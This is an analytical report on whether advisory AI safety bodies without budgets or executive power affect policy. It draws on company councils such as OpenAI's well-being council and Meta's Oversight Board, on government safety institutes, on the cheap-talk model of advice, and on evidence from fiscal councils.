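# Whether advisory AI safety bodies without budgets or executive power change policy and preparedness

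## What advisory bodies can do and how their effect is measured

An advisory body on AI safety studies the risks of artificial intelligence and gives findings or recommendations that nobody is legally required to follow. The government, legislature, international organisation or company that appoints the body and receives its advice is its convenor. Much of the recent advice concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

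Advisory bodies are much older than AI safety. The US federal government alone had 1,021 advisory committees in fiscal year 2023, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), a Congressional Research Service guide to the 1972 statute on such committees. Observers disagree about how much these bodies change, partly because they count different things.

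### Two missing powers

An advisory body has no executive authority, meaning it cannot order, forbid, license or penalise. Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), for example, committees only advise, and federal officials make the final decision on their recommendations. An advisory body also has no budgetary authority, meaning it cannot allocate public or company money to anything beyond its own running costs.

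An advisory body can have its own budget and still lack authority over public spending. The UK's Climate Change Committee (CCC), which recommends national limits on greenhouse gas emissions, had a staff of 30 and about £3.7 million a year when *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018) assessed its first decade. It could pay for modelling but not for a flood barrier. The governments it advised also funded it.

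Some bodies are borderline cases. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, an overview from before the changes of 2025, lists grants of up to £200,000 that the UK's safety institute offered to outside researchers. That institute therefore allocates a little public money, but it has no authority over what a hospital or a power company spends on protecting itself. The European Union's AI Office is clearly outside the definition, because it can investigate breaches of the EU's AI Act and ask developers for corrective action.

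An advisory body can also stop being purely advisory later, if a legislature gives it power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US proposals under which a regulator in the Commerce Department would run a testing regime and the government could block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026.

### What an advisory body may have instead

Advisory bodies are usually appointed for their expertise. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation, bars UN employees from serving, and requires all members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

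Some bodies also have access to information that outsiders lack. The US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that the testers could assess the models' underlying capabilities.

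That access depends on developers' consent. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capability for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the same section, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

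Publicity can make up for some of an advisory body's lack of formal power. The CCC has no formal means of changing government policy. Averchenkova and colleagues explain that it relies on the embarrassment of a bad assessment and on the threat that environmental groups will sue ministers for missing their statutory targets. US committees under FACA must generally meet in public and deposit any reports with the Library of Congress, but committees made up wholly of federal employees are exempt. Publicity can also end, and the Associated Press (2026) found in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*).

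A few advisory bodies benefit from a duty to respond, which requires the addressee to reply to their recommendations, usually in public and by a deadline. A stricter version, comply or explain, requires the addressee to follow the advice or give reasons for not doing so. The UK government has a statutory duty to respond to the CCC's annual progress report. UN member states have no such duty towards the scientific panel, but its co-chairs present its annual report at a two-day conference and may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

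Last, a body may have influence because someone with power listens to it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. Critics fear the arrangement will make CAISSI less independent, while others expect it to bring more prominence and perhaps more money.

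### Four kinds of body in AI

Temporary commissions answer a question set by their convenor, deliver a report and dissolve. The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as a temporary commission, and the UN Secretary-General appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on AI to propose arrangements for international governance. Such commissions have usually disbanded by the time a government acts on their report or fails to.

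Standing scientific panels publish at intervals and mostly summarise research. The UN panel must produce one report a year, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The General Assembly wants the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The United Nations describes the panel as an "early-warning system and evidence engine". The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has released its first preliminary report*.

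Government safety institutes test models and study their risks, usually without power over the developers. The UK opened the first on 2 November 2023 by making its Frontier AI Taskforce permanent, as the government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a government paper published the same day, stated that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It is now called the AI Security Institute and belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Unlike the other kinds of advisory body, these institutes have staff who run their own experiments.

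Company councils are groups of outsiders that a developer invites to comment on its products or principles. The developer decides what they see and can close the council at will. Google announced one in March 2019 and cancelled it in early April after protests over its membership. A board committee that can hold back a release has executive authority, so it is not an advisory body even if it is called one.

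The AI bodies that recur in the following sections are these:

| Body | Kind | Convenor | Dates | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Temporary commission | US Congress | 2018–2021 | Unclear; possibly the President |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Standing committee | US Congress, by statute | Mandate from 2021 | Unclear; possibly the President |
| UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI | Temporary commission | UN Secretary-General | 2023–2024 | Nobody |
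| International AI Safety Report | Standing scientific panel | UK government, after the 2023 Bletchley summit | From 2023 | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Standing scientific panel | UN General Assembly | Created August 2025; first term February 2026 to February 2029 | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | Safety institute | UK government | From November 2023 | Nobody |
| CAISSI | Safety institute | US Commerce Department | From 2023, under earlier names | Nobody |
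| Google's external advisory council | Company council | Google | March–April 2019 | Nobody |

The two unclear entries come from an ambiguity in US law. FACA requires the President to report to Congress on the public recommendations of a "presidential advisory committee", with proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Stuessy and Marchsteiner apply that term only to committees created by presidential directive, and they find no similar duty for other committees. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) defines the term more broadly, to include any committee that Congress authorised "to advise the President". The National AI Advisory Committee was created by statute but must report to the President as well as to committees of Congress, so it could be classified either way. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, from which President Trump commissioned a report on AI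 risks in 2026, is a clearer case because a presidential directive created it.

This report draws three comparisons from other fields, where advisory bodies have longer records. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and issues safety recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation must reply to them within 90 days. The CCC recommends five-year caps on UK emissions, called carbon budgets, and reports each year on whether policy is keeping to them. Fiscal councils independently check a government's budget forecasts or its compliance with its own spending rules, and in some countries the finance ministry must comply or explain why not.

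### From a reply to a lower risk

Claims that advice succeeded usually rest on one of five measures, each closer than the last to what a convenor should care about. They are whether the addressee replied; whether it accepted the recommendation, meaning that it agreed in writing; whether it implemented the recommendation, meaning that the recommended action has happened; whether the action was funded, if it needed money; and whether the risk fell. "Uptake" can mean acceptance, implementation or funding, so a percentage for uptake means little unless the reader knows which one was measured.

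Some recommendations are lost at every step. When the addressee has no duty to respond, many never get a reply. A reply may also commit the addressee to nothing. UK ministers, for example, often answered the CCC with promises to "explore" a proposal or "consult on" it. Acceptance can also be partial. In 2016 Parliament adopted the CCC's headline figure for the fifth carbon budget, a 57% cut in emissions by 2030, but left out the international shipping that the committee had wanted to include. Scoring such cases takes judgment, and Averchenkova and colleagues, one of whom had sat on the committee, scored this one as partly implemented.

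More recommendations are lost at the implementation stage, because ministers change, bills fail and other business comes first. Whether a recommendation counts as implemented also depends on how the recommended action is defined. Parliament carried out the CCC's advice if the action was legislating a target, since it passed the target into law. The record is weaker if the action was cutting emissions, because by 2018 a gap had opened between the legislated targets and the policies for meeting them.

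Funding is a separate decision, often made by someone else. The executive order of June 2026 gives several agencies tasks with deadlines of 30 or 60 days, all "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the work can stall if Congress does not fund it. Funded work may still fail to lower the risk. This is hard to measure for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no before-and-after counts like those for road deaths or tonnes of carbon. People who assess preparedness for AI therefore use substitutes such as test results, staffing or completed exercises.

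The steps also fit some bodies badly. A scientific panel that avoids prescriptions gives governments no recommendations to accept or reject. A safety institute may privately tell a developer about a flaw, which the developer may fix before release. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements, and such improvements can happen without a published recommendation to count.

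Different measures of an advisory body's success can give very different results. Suppose a commission makes 100 recommendations to a government, which answers 80, accepts 40 and carries out 20. Of those 20, it would have carried out 12 anyway, because officials had already planned them or a court was about to require them. The commission can truthfully report a success rate of 40% (acceptance) or 20% (implementation), but only 8% of its recommendations changed what the government did.

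That last figure is the counterfactual effect, the part of a change that would not have happened without the advice. It is the hardest to find because nobody observes the 12. Analysts can count letters and statutes, but they must estimate what the government would have done without the advice. If the true number were 6 or 16 instead of 12, the published record would look the same, but the effect would be 14% with 6 and 4% with 16.

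There are reasons to expect the 12 to be large. Convenors tend to ask for advice on matters where they already mean to act, and advisers try to recommend measures that convenors might adopt. The CCC talked constantly with officials to work out what was feasible. This is sensible, but it raises the acceptance rate without necessarily changing the outcome.

Others may also be pressing for what an advisory body recommends. Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the UN scientific panel the direct product of a recommendation by the High-Level Advisory Body. The panel does exist, but member states were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which they promised to create it, while the advisory body was writing its final report. Whether they would have created the panel without the advice is a matter of judgement.

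Counting recommendations can also understate a body's effect, because it leaves out bad plans that officials quietly dropped after a warning and arguments that the opposition used years later. It gives each recommendation equal weight, although one of the eight in the example might matter more than the other 99 together. Analysts can narrow the uncertainty by comparing a government's plans before and after the advice, or by looking at similar countries that had no such body. AI bodies are still too few, and their records too short, for either method to give a precise answer.

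There are three main views of these bodies. The first is that advice without power changes little, and can even delay regulation by letting whoever convened the body cite it as evidence of action. The second is that advisers matter because their findings reach people who can legislate, spend or hold back a product. The third is that advice works when somebody has to respond to it.

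## The view that advice without power changes little and can delay regulation

Sceptics argue that a minister who restricts a popular AI product annoys its users and investors, and that a company that holds one back loses revenue to a rival. The adviser who recommended the restriction loses nothing either way and cannot penalise anyone for ignoring it. Sceptics therefore expect the governments and companies that convene advisory bodies to take the advice that is easy to follow or that suits them and to drop the rest, so a high acceptance rate does not count against their view.

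Critics also argue that powerless advice can do harm by making an unregulated activity look supervised. They call this "ethics washing", after "greenwashing", in which a company advertises environmental virtues it lacks. A company with a council of professors can point to it when a legislator asks who checks its products, and the legislator may then see less need for a law. The company also gains credibility from the professors' reputations for decisions they did not make and may have opposed.

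*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of audits. It argues that a developer's internal audit easily becomes "safety-washing", and that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. It calls for a standing board to set audit standards, like those in aviation, nuclear energy, accounting and medicines, and for the people doing the checks to have power. One example it gives is crewed spaceflight, where managers gave lower-level decision-makers more power to veto a step when they noticed a problem.

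Only cases in which advisers disagreed with their convenor can test the claim that advice changes little, because a convenor who agreed with the advice might have acted the same way without it. The claim that advice delays regulation is much harder to test, because that requires finding a law that would have passed sooner without the advice.

### A model of advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses when advice is worth listening to. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Both know that they want somewhat different things. The sender gives up nothing by sending the message and the receiver cannot check it, so economists call such advice "cheap talk".

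In the standard worked example, the state of the world is a single number, m, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It might be how dangerous a new AI model is, with 0 for harmless. A minister chooses a level of restriction, y, and wants it to match the danger, so the minister's loss is (y − m)². The adviser is more cautious and wants a restriction of m + b, where b is the adviser's bias, so the adviser's loss is (y − m − b)².

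Suppose b is 0.1 and the minister believes whatever figure the adviser reports. An adviser who observes a danger of 0.5 will then report 0.6 to get the restriction he prefers. If the minister foresees this and subtracts 0.1, the adviser will add 0.2, and so on, so no exact report is credible. A vague report can be credible if the adviser reports only which of several intervals contains the true value, and the intervals are so wide that exaggerating by one interval would produce a stricter restriction than even he wants.

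One condition fixes the widths. When the adviser names an interval, the minister's best choice is its midpoint. An adviser who finds the danger exactly on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise he would misreport values near the border. The border plus b must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has width d, then N intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when

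Nd + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since d has to be greater than zero, N different messages are credible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With b = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the adviser can use at most two. Solving 2d + 0.4 = 1 puts the split at 0.3. If the adviser reports "below 0.3", the minister chooses 0.15, and if the adviser reports "above 0.3", the minister chooses 0.65. An adviser who observes exactly 0.3 would like a restriction of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. A smaller bias allows more detailed advice, with up to three messages at b = 0.05 and seven at b = 0.01. At b = 0.25 or more, the adviser cannot credibly send even two different messages, so the advice conveys nothing.

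The result implies that a minister learns less from the warnings of a body known for caution than from its reassurances, even though the body exists to give warnings. In the example, the reassuring message narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, while the alarming one leaves a range 0.7 wide.

By the same arithmetic, moderately biased advice can be worth a good deal, perhaps more than sceptics assume. Without advice, the minister's average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The two crude messages reduce it to about 0.031, a fall of 63%. Advice becomes worthless only when the two sides' goals are far apart. These figures are upper limits, however, because the model always allows another outcome in which the adviser says nothing useful and the minister does not listen.

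The cheap-talk model does not apply to evidence that the receiver can test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot lie. Withholding then tends to fail too. Suppose an adviser always wants more restriction and can prove how dangerous an AI model is. If he has strong evidence of danger, he will show it. A minister who sees nothing will infer that the evidence is weaker than that, so an adviser with fairly strong evidence will show his as well. The same reasoning applies to each weaker level of evidence, until the minister infers from silence that there is little danger. An outside evaluator who can reproduce a dangerous behaviour in front of the developer can also prove the danger, and so does not need the developer's trust.

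The model assumes that the adviser knows more than the person who decides. Most company councils offer judgements about products, but the company holds the data. The model therefore fits a panel of scientists briefing a minister better than it fits a group of professors whom a company briefs once a quarter. For company councils, the sceptics' case rests more on their simpler argument about cost.

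### Three company councils

In 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and advise on hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

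The council gave no advice, so its history does not show whether Google would have followed any. Sceptics would have a stronger case if Google had closed the council to escape unwelcome advice rather than because of pressure from its own staff.

Axon, the US company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that worked for about four years. In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and performed worse for some groups than others. Axon agreed not to sell such a product for the time being, even though it was a commercial opportunity. The board's influence is less clear, because San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using face recognition a month earlier and any launch would have met resistance. The commitment also lasted only as long as Axon wanted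 it to. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras with face recognition.

In 2022 Axon asked the board about a limited pilot in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted 8 to 4 against it. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a far wider use than the pilot the board had just rejected. The board objected publicly. Within days Axon had paused the project and nine of the board's 12 members had resigned.

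The private vote did not stop Smith. The pause came only after a public dispute in which the board was one of many critics. Members of a powerless board can penalize a company only by resigning, and they can do that only once. The resignations removed the people most likely to object to the product idea, which Axon kept.

OpenAI's council on well-being is the most recent of the three. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the announcement of 14 October, says the members will advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It also says "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", which sceptics could cite in support of their view. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026), the council had eight members. They come mostly from psychology, child development and research on technology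 and mental health.

OpenAI has used some of the council members' advice. Before the council formally existed, the company consulted individual members on which parental controls to build first and on the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would soon be able to designate a trusted contact. The company had worked on this feature with experts from the council and from a separate network of physicians. OpenAI had its own reasons to want these features, and it did not have to give up a product to add them.

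OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed "adult mode", a product that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, in October 2025, the same month the company presented the council. He had also suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, the text of a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026, gives the fullest account of what followed. Council members had expressed strong reservations, but OpenAI told them at a meeting in January 2026 that it was going ahead.

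The members were furious and unanimous. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and one cited people who had taken their own lives after forming intense bonds with it. They also warned that minors would find ways to gain access. According to OpenAI's data, its system for predicting users' ages had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given as many as 12 million of them access. A spokeswoman replied that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

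OpenAI postponed the launch in early March. It said that other products had priority, and the Journal's sources added internal concerns and technical difficulties. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. Accounts of the reasons differ over the council's part in them:

- The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) credits all three groups in its title. It also notes that OpenAI had shut down its video app, Sora, earlier the same week.
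- Business Today (2026), summarising the Financial Times, mentions the concerns of employees and investors.
- heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, also working from the Financial Times, describes investors' criticism and internal resistance as reportedly decisive, and adds that the mode would have contributed little to the business.
- Android Authority gives the company's own explanation, which is that it wants to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides.

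OpenAI did what the council wanted, at least for now, but the order of events suggests that the council had less effect than the outcome alone would imply. The council unanimously objected in January, and the plan did not change. OpenAI dropped it only once investors and staff were against it and the company was cutting side projects. By then, OpenAI also had less to lose by following the advice. The council may still have helped to persuade the staff or the investors, and nobody outside the company can rule that out.

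These councils mostly got their way on details, but when a product was at stake they lost or won late. The exception is Axon's 2019 decision on face recognition. But these are only three cases, and all three became known because something went wrong. The public record probably understates how often companies take their councils' advice, because companies that do so quietly don't make headlines.

### Binding rulings and optional advice at Meta

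Meta's Oversight Board has both binding and advisory powers, which allows a comparison within a single body. Its members, who include academics, lawyers and former politicians, review decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that its rulings on individual posts are binding. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's general rules. Meta doesn't have to adopt these recommendations, but it must respond publicly to each one within 60 days.

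The Oversight Board's binding power is narrow. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), people and Meta submitted 558,235 cases in 2024, and the Board issued 65 decisions. In 31 of those 65 cases, Meta reversed its original decision on the post after the Board selected it for review, so the prospect of a ruling was enough to change the outcome. Meta is free to refuse the 48 recommendations the Board made that year, which concern rules for billions of users.

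The Board's staff rate the outcome of each recommendation and ask Meta for proof. As of 18 August 2025, their latest published table covers all 315 recommendations since January 2021. Percentages here are shares of that total.

| Status, as scored by the Oversight Board | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
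| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports it as done or as existing practice, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined after a feasibility study | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

The Board's headline figure is much higher than the first row of the table. It counts 74% of 317 recommendations as implemented, in progress or already Meta's practice, although the matching rows of the table come to 243 of 315, or 77%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a still higher figure. The company reports that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations that it had answered by 31 December 2025, which includes recommendations it has promised only to consider. The Board's success rate is therefore 19%, 34%, 74% or 80%, depending on who does the scoring and what they count, and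 only the two lower figures describe changes that an outsider could verify.

Individual entries show how the gap arises. When Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow how posts spread, the Board recommended that the tool's former users get access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. The Board specified in advance that Meta should prove this by handing over a complete list of those users and showing that at least 75% of them had got access in time. In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta describes a new application portal, declines on privacy grounds to share the list, and lists the recommendation as "Complete", though it labels its commitment "Implementing in Part". Another recommendation asked for a survey in which at least 75% of researchers found the replacement adequate for their work. Meta closed that one too,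 citing its continuing contact with users without mentioning a survey.

Yet some of the Oversight Board's optional advice had effects that the Board could measure. Meta began labelling AI-generated or altered content in May 2024, after a recommendation in a case about a doctored video of President Biden. Over 29 days that October, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook alone. Meta also ended its near-total ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to refer to people it lists as dangerous. The Board then found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word in a sample of widely viewed posts. These changes in what people could see and post are hard to explain on a strict version of the sceptical view. A sceptic can answer that Meta gave up little by adding labels and allowing more speech.

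Meta's overhaul of its rules in January 2025 was a harder test for the Oversight Board, because it was the largest change to the policies that the Board existed to advise on. The company removed restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on describing women as household objects, and said that it would stop scanning proactively for less severe violations. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported that the Board responded in April with a rebuke and 17 recommendations. By then the new rules had been in force for three months.

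The difference in compliance between rulings and advice supports the sceptics, but some of it would remain even if both were binding. Restoring one post is easy, while rewriting a rule for billions of users can take years of engineering.

The Board also depends on money that Meta pays into an irrevocable trust. In May 2026 Meta committed further funds to keep the Board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), but the Board did not disclose the amount. The trust protects the Board from sudden closure of the kind that ended Google's council, but not from a decision by Meta not to renew its funding. After five years of cases, Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* found few people satisfied with the result.

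### The European Union's expert group

Governments are also accused of ethics washing. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements for AI systems: human oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; fairness and non-discrimination; social and environmental well-being; and accountability.

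Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, attacked the guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day they appeared. He wrote that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists and that industry dominated it. He and a colleague had drafted a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, the chair, a former president of Nokia, asked them to drop the word "non-negotiable", and other members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published text used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger argued that industry was cultivating ethical debate to gain time, distract the public and prevent or delay effective regulation. He still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

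His account of the drafting is first-hand and specific, and it supports the claim that companies on an advisory body can soften what it recommends. The claim about delay is a prediction that can be checked against later events. In July 2019, three months after the guidelines, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation as a candidate for president of the Commission. The Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and a draft law, the AI Act, in April 2021. The Act became law in 2024.

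Defenders of the group point out that parts of its work are in that law. The Commission's memorandum to the 2021 draft traces the proposed requirements for high-risk AI systems to the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency are now legal duties for providers of such systems, and the Act's preamble lists all seven of the group's requirements. The Act also partly restores one of the red lines. The group's second report, in June 2019, called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the Act prohibits certain kinds of social scoring. It does not restore the red line on autonomous weapons, because it exempts military systems, and it leaves environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes.

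The voluntary guidelines thus became a draft for the binding Act, which is close to the opposite of what Metzinger feared. This does not show that the group caused the Act. The Commission had appointed it as part of a strategy that already included work on legal rules, and the European Parliament was separately pressing for bans. The group's influence is clearer in the wording of the requirements than in the decision to legislate. Companies could also cite the guidelines for several years while no AI law applied to them. But this was a delay only if the Commission would have been ready to propose a law before April 2021 without the group, and in 2018 it had no bill prepared.

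## The view that advice works by informing people who do have power

Sceptics concentrate on the adviser and the minister or executive who must act, while other writers pay more attention to everyone else who hears the advice. Legislators can amend a budget, voters can remove a government, journalists can embarrass it, and investors can charge it higher interest. If an advisory body gives these people reliable information, they can press a minister who would have ignored the same advice given in private.

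On this view, having no power also makes an adviser easier to believe. A regulator that warns of a danger may be defending its past decisions or asking for a larger budget. An advisory body has no rules of its own to defend, so its bias is probably smaller. In Crawford and Sobel's model, listeners can believe more detailed advice when the adviser is less biased.

Some governments go further and forbid their advisers to recommend policies, as the UK does with the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the economy and the public finances. Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof (2017) explain in *The Political Economy of Fiscal Transparency and Independent Fiscal Councils* that the reason is that opinions on policy could draw a fiscal council into party politics and undermine its independence.

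### A council that can only publish

Economists have worked out this argument in detail for fiscal councils, which assess a government's budget but cannot change it. Governments tend to overspend. Roel Beetsma and Xavier Debrun, writing for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, found that 13 of 22 rich countries ran a deficit in every year from 2009 to 2017, using forecasts for the last three years. Their model in *Fiscal Councils* (2016) showed how a council could reduce such deficits with "no direct lever" on fiscal policy. The 2017 paper, written with Randolph Sloof, develops this argument.

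A party is in office and will soon face an election. Its competence is the amount of public services it can deliver from given resources. Voters want a competent government but cannot observe competence directly. They see only the services they receive, which before the election are

services = competence + luck + borrowing

After the election, whoever is in office must repay the debt, so services then equal competence minus the amount borrowed. Voters do not know how much of the first total came from luck, such as a good year for the economy. They also do not know how much the government really borrowed, because governments own assets that are hard to value and can use creative accounting. A government can therefore borrow more than voters expect and hope they mistake the extra services for competence.

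Suppose competence and luck each typically raise or lower the value of services by £10 billion (one standard deviation). After subtracting the borrowing they assume, voters find services £10 billion better than they expected. Since competence and luck vary equally, voters attribute half of the surprise, £5 billion, to competence. If the government had secretly borrowed another £1 billion, the surprise would have been £11 billion, and voters would have attributed £5.5 billion to competence, £0.5 billion more.

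A council's report gives voters another source of evidence, so they rely less on the services they see. The share of hidden borrowing that they mistake for competence is

L / (C + L + R)

Each letter stands for a precision, which is one divided by a variance. C is the precision of voters' earlier beliefs about competence. L is the precision of services as a guide to competence, which is high when luck varies little. R is the precision of the council's report, which is zero if there is no council. The table applies the model to an election in which the two parties start level.

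| What the council reports on | Apparent competence from a hidden £1 billion | Rise in the chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no council) | £0.50 billion | 2.8 percentage points |
| Competence, with a typical error of £10 billion | £0.33 billion | 1.6 percentage points |
| Competence, with a typical error of £5 billion | £0.17 billion | 0.7 percentage points |
| Luck, with a typical error of £10 billion | £0.67 billion | 3.3 percentage points |

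The best policy for society would be to borrow until the last pound spent today was worth exactly as much as a pound spent after the election. The government goes on borrowing until the last pound is worth only

p − vB

of a later pound. Here p is its chance of re-election, v is the rise in that chance from borrowing one more pound, and B is the value of winning to the party. A party that expects to win half the time counts only half the cost of repayment, because its rival may have to bear the rest. The product vB is the temptation to look competent. A good report on competence reduces v, and with it the amount the government wants to borrow.

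Voters know that every government is tempted to borrow extra, and they subtract the amount they expect, so the borrowing does not fool them. But a government that borrowed less than they expected would look incompetent, so each government borrows too much and gains no votes by it. If voters care only about competence, a council makes both them and the government better off. Voters also benefit because they re-elect competent governments more often.

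The last row of the table shows that the wrong kind of information can make things worse. Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof's 2021 revision of *The political economy of fiscal transparency and independent fiscal councils* lets a council report separately on competence, luck and debt. If voters know more about luck, they can allow for it, which makes good services stronger evidence of competence. This gives governments a stronger incentive to fake good services with borrowed money. That is awkward for fiscal councils, because many of them produce or check economic forecasts, which the revised paper links to information about luck.

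In the model, a party that voters like for its ideology or its leader has more to lose if a council exposes it as incompetent. Exposure would lower its chance of re-election, so it would care less about repaying debt later and might borrow more. Such a party may also prefer to have no council, or one with little money and little access to information. Horvath (2018) notes in *EU Independent Fiscal Institutions* that Hungary dismantled its fiscal council after the council criticised government policy, and later created a different one. The model suggests that advisers are most at risk when a government is popular for reasons unrelated to its competence.

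### Budget forecasts and spending rules in 27 countries

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published the main test of these ideas, *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018). The paper used data from 27 EU countries, whose governments have published comparable budget forecasts since the euro began in 1999. It tested whether countries with a council had better forecasts and kept more closely to their own numerical limits on deficits and spending.

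They measured forecast error by comparing the forecast a government made one year ahead with the estimate published a year after the event. They then estimated a council's effect, allowing for lasting differences between countries, events that affected all countries in the same year, debt, the state of the economy and the strictness of fiscal rules. The "primary balance" in their results is the government's budget balance before interest payments.

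| Outcome | Estimated difference with a council | Standard error | Significant at the 10% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism of growth forecasts | 0.34 percentage points lower | 0.29 | No |
| Size of errors in growth forecasts | 0.25 percentage points larger | 0.43 | No |
| Optimism of primary balance forecasts | 0.74% of GDP lower | 0.53 | No |
| Size of errors in primary balance forecasts | 1.13% of GDP smaller | 0.60 | Yes |
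| Margin of compliance with deficit and spending rules | 1.06% of GDP better | 0.55 | Yes |

The two significant differences are large. Reducing the error by 1.13% of GDP would remove about two thirds of the average error in the sample. But significance at the 10% level is a weak standard. If councils made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least this strong in up to one sample in ten.

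The results fit the theory fairly well. Banks and international organisations also publish growth forecasts, so an absurd forecast from a finance ministry will stand out even without a council. Governments have much less competition in forecasting their own budgets, so a council can add more there. The benefit for compliance did not extend to limits on total debt, which depends on decades of past borrowing and on shocks that ministers cannot control.

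The evidence on optimism is weaker than Beetsma and colleagues imply when they conclude that councils seem to eliminate optimistic bias in budget forecasts. The difference is not statistically significant in their main estimate, and it reaches the 10% level only when they allow two years for a council to take effect.

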